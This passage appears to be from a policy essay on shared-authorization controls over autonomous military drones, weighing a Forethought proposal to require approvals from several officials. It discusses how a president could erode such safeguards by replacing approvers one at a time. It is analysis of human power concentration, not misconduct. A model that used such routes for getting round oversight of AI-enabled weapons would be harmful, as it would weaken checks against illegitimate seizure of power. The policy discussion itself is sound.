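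The approvals would constrain the president more if some came from people the president couldn't dismiss, such as judges or officials chosen by the legislature. If a state's Guard drones also needed regular authorization from both the governor and the federal government, the state could ground them without owning a large computer or fighting anybody. But Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas could have used that power in 1957 to obstruct a lawful order. An enemy might also attack while officials were still collecting approvals.

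In the United States, such a rule might conflict with the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The president alone can order even a nuclear launch, although two officers must act together to carry it out. Congress might do better to refuse to pay for autonomous weapons that lack shared controls, but a president could challenge that too.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove some of its safeguards, but thinks they would still help because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and would never set out to create one. That is plausible for a general or a company leader, who would have to dismantle the controls in front of colleagues. But a president could replace the people whose approval is needed one at a time over several years, giving an ordinary reason for each change.
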